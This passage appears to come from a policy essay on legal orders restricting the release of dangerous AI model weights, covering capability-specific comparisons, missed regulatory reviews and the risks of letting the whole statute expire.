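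Testers should compare models on the ability that justified the order, instead of on general performance and training compute as in the 2025 rule. A new open model that was equally good at hacking would then not end an order based on biology. A stolen copy held by one government would not end an order either, because criminals and terrorists would still lack the model.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses a review. If the order lapses, a dangerous model could be released because the regulator had too few testers. If the order continues, it could stay in force after it stops being useful, as the limit on 56-bit encryption did. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the order once, for perhaps 30 days, and then let it lapse unless a judge agreed to continue it. This would also help the law survive a First Amendment challenge.

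An expiry date for the whole statute is riskier. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents kept the export rules going under emergency powers until Congress replaced the Act with ECRA in 2018. They might not be able to do this for a ban on publishing weights, because the emergency powers law protects exports of "informational materials", and developers would argue that weights qualify.
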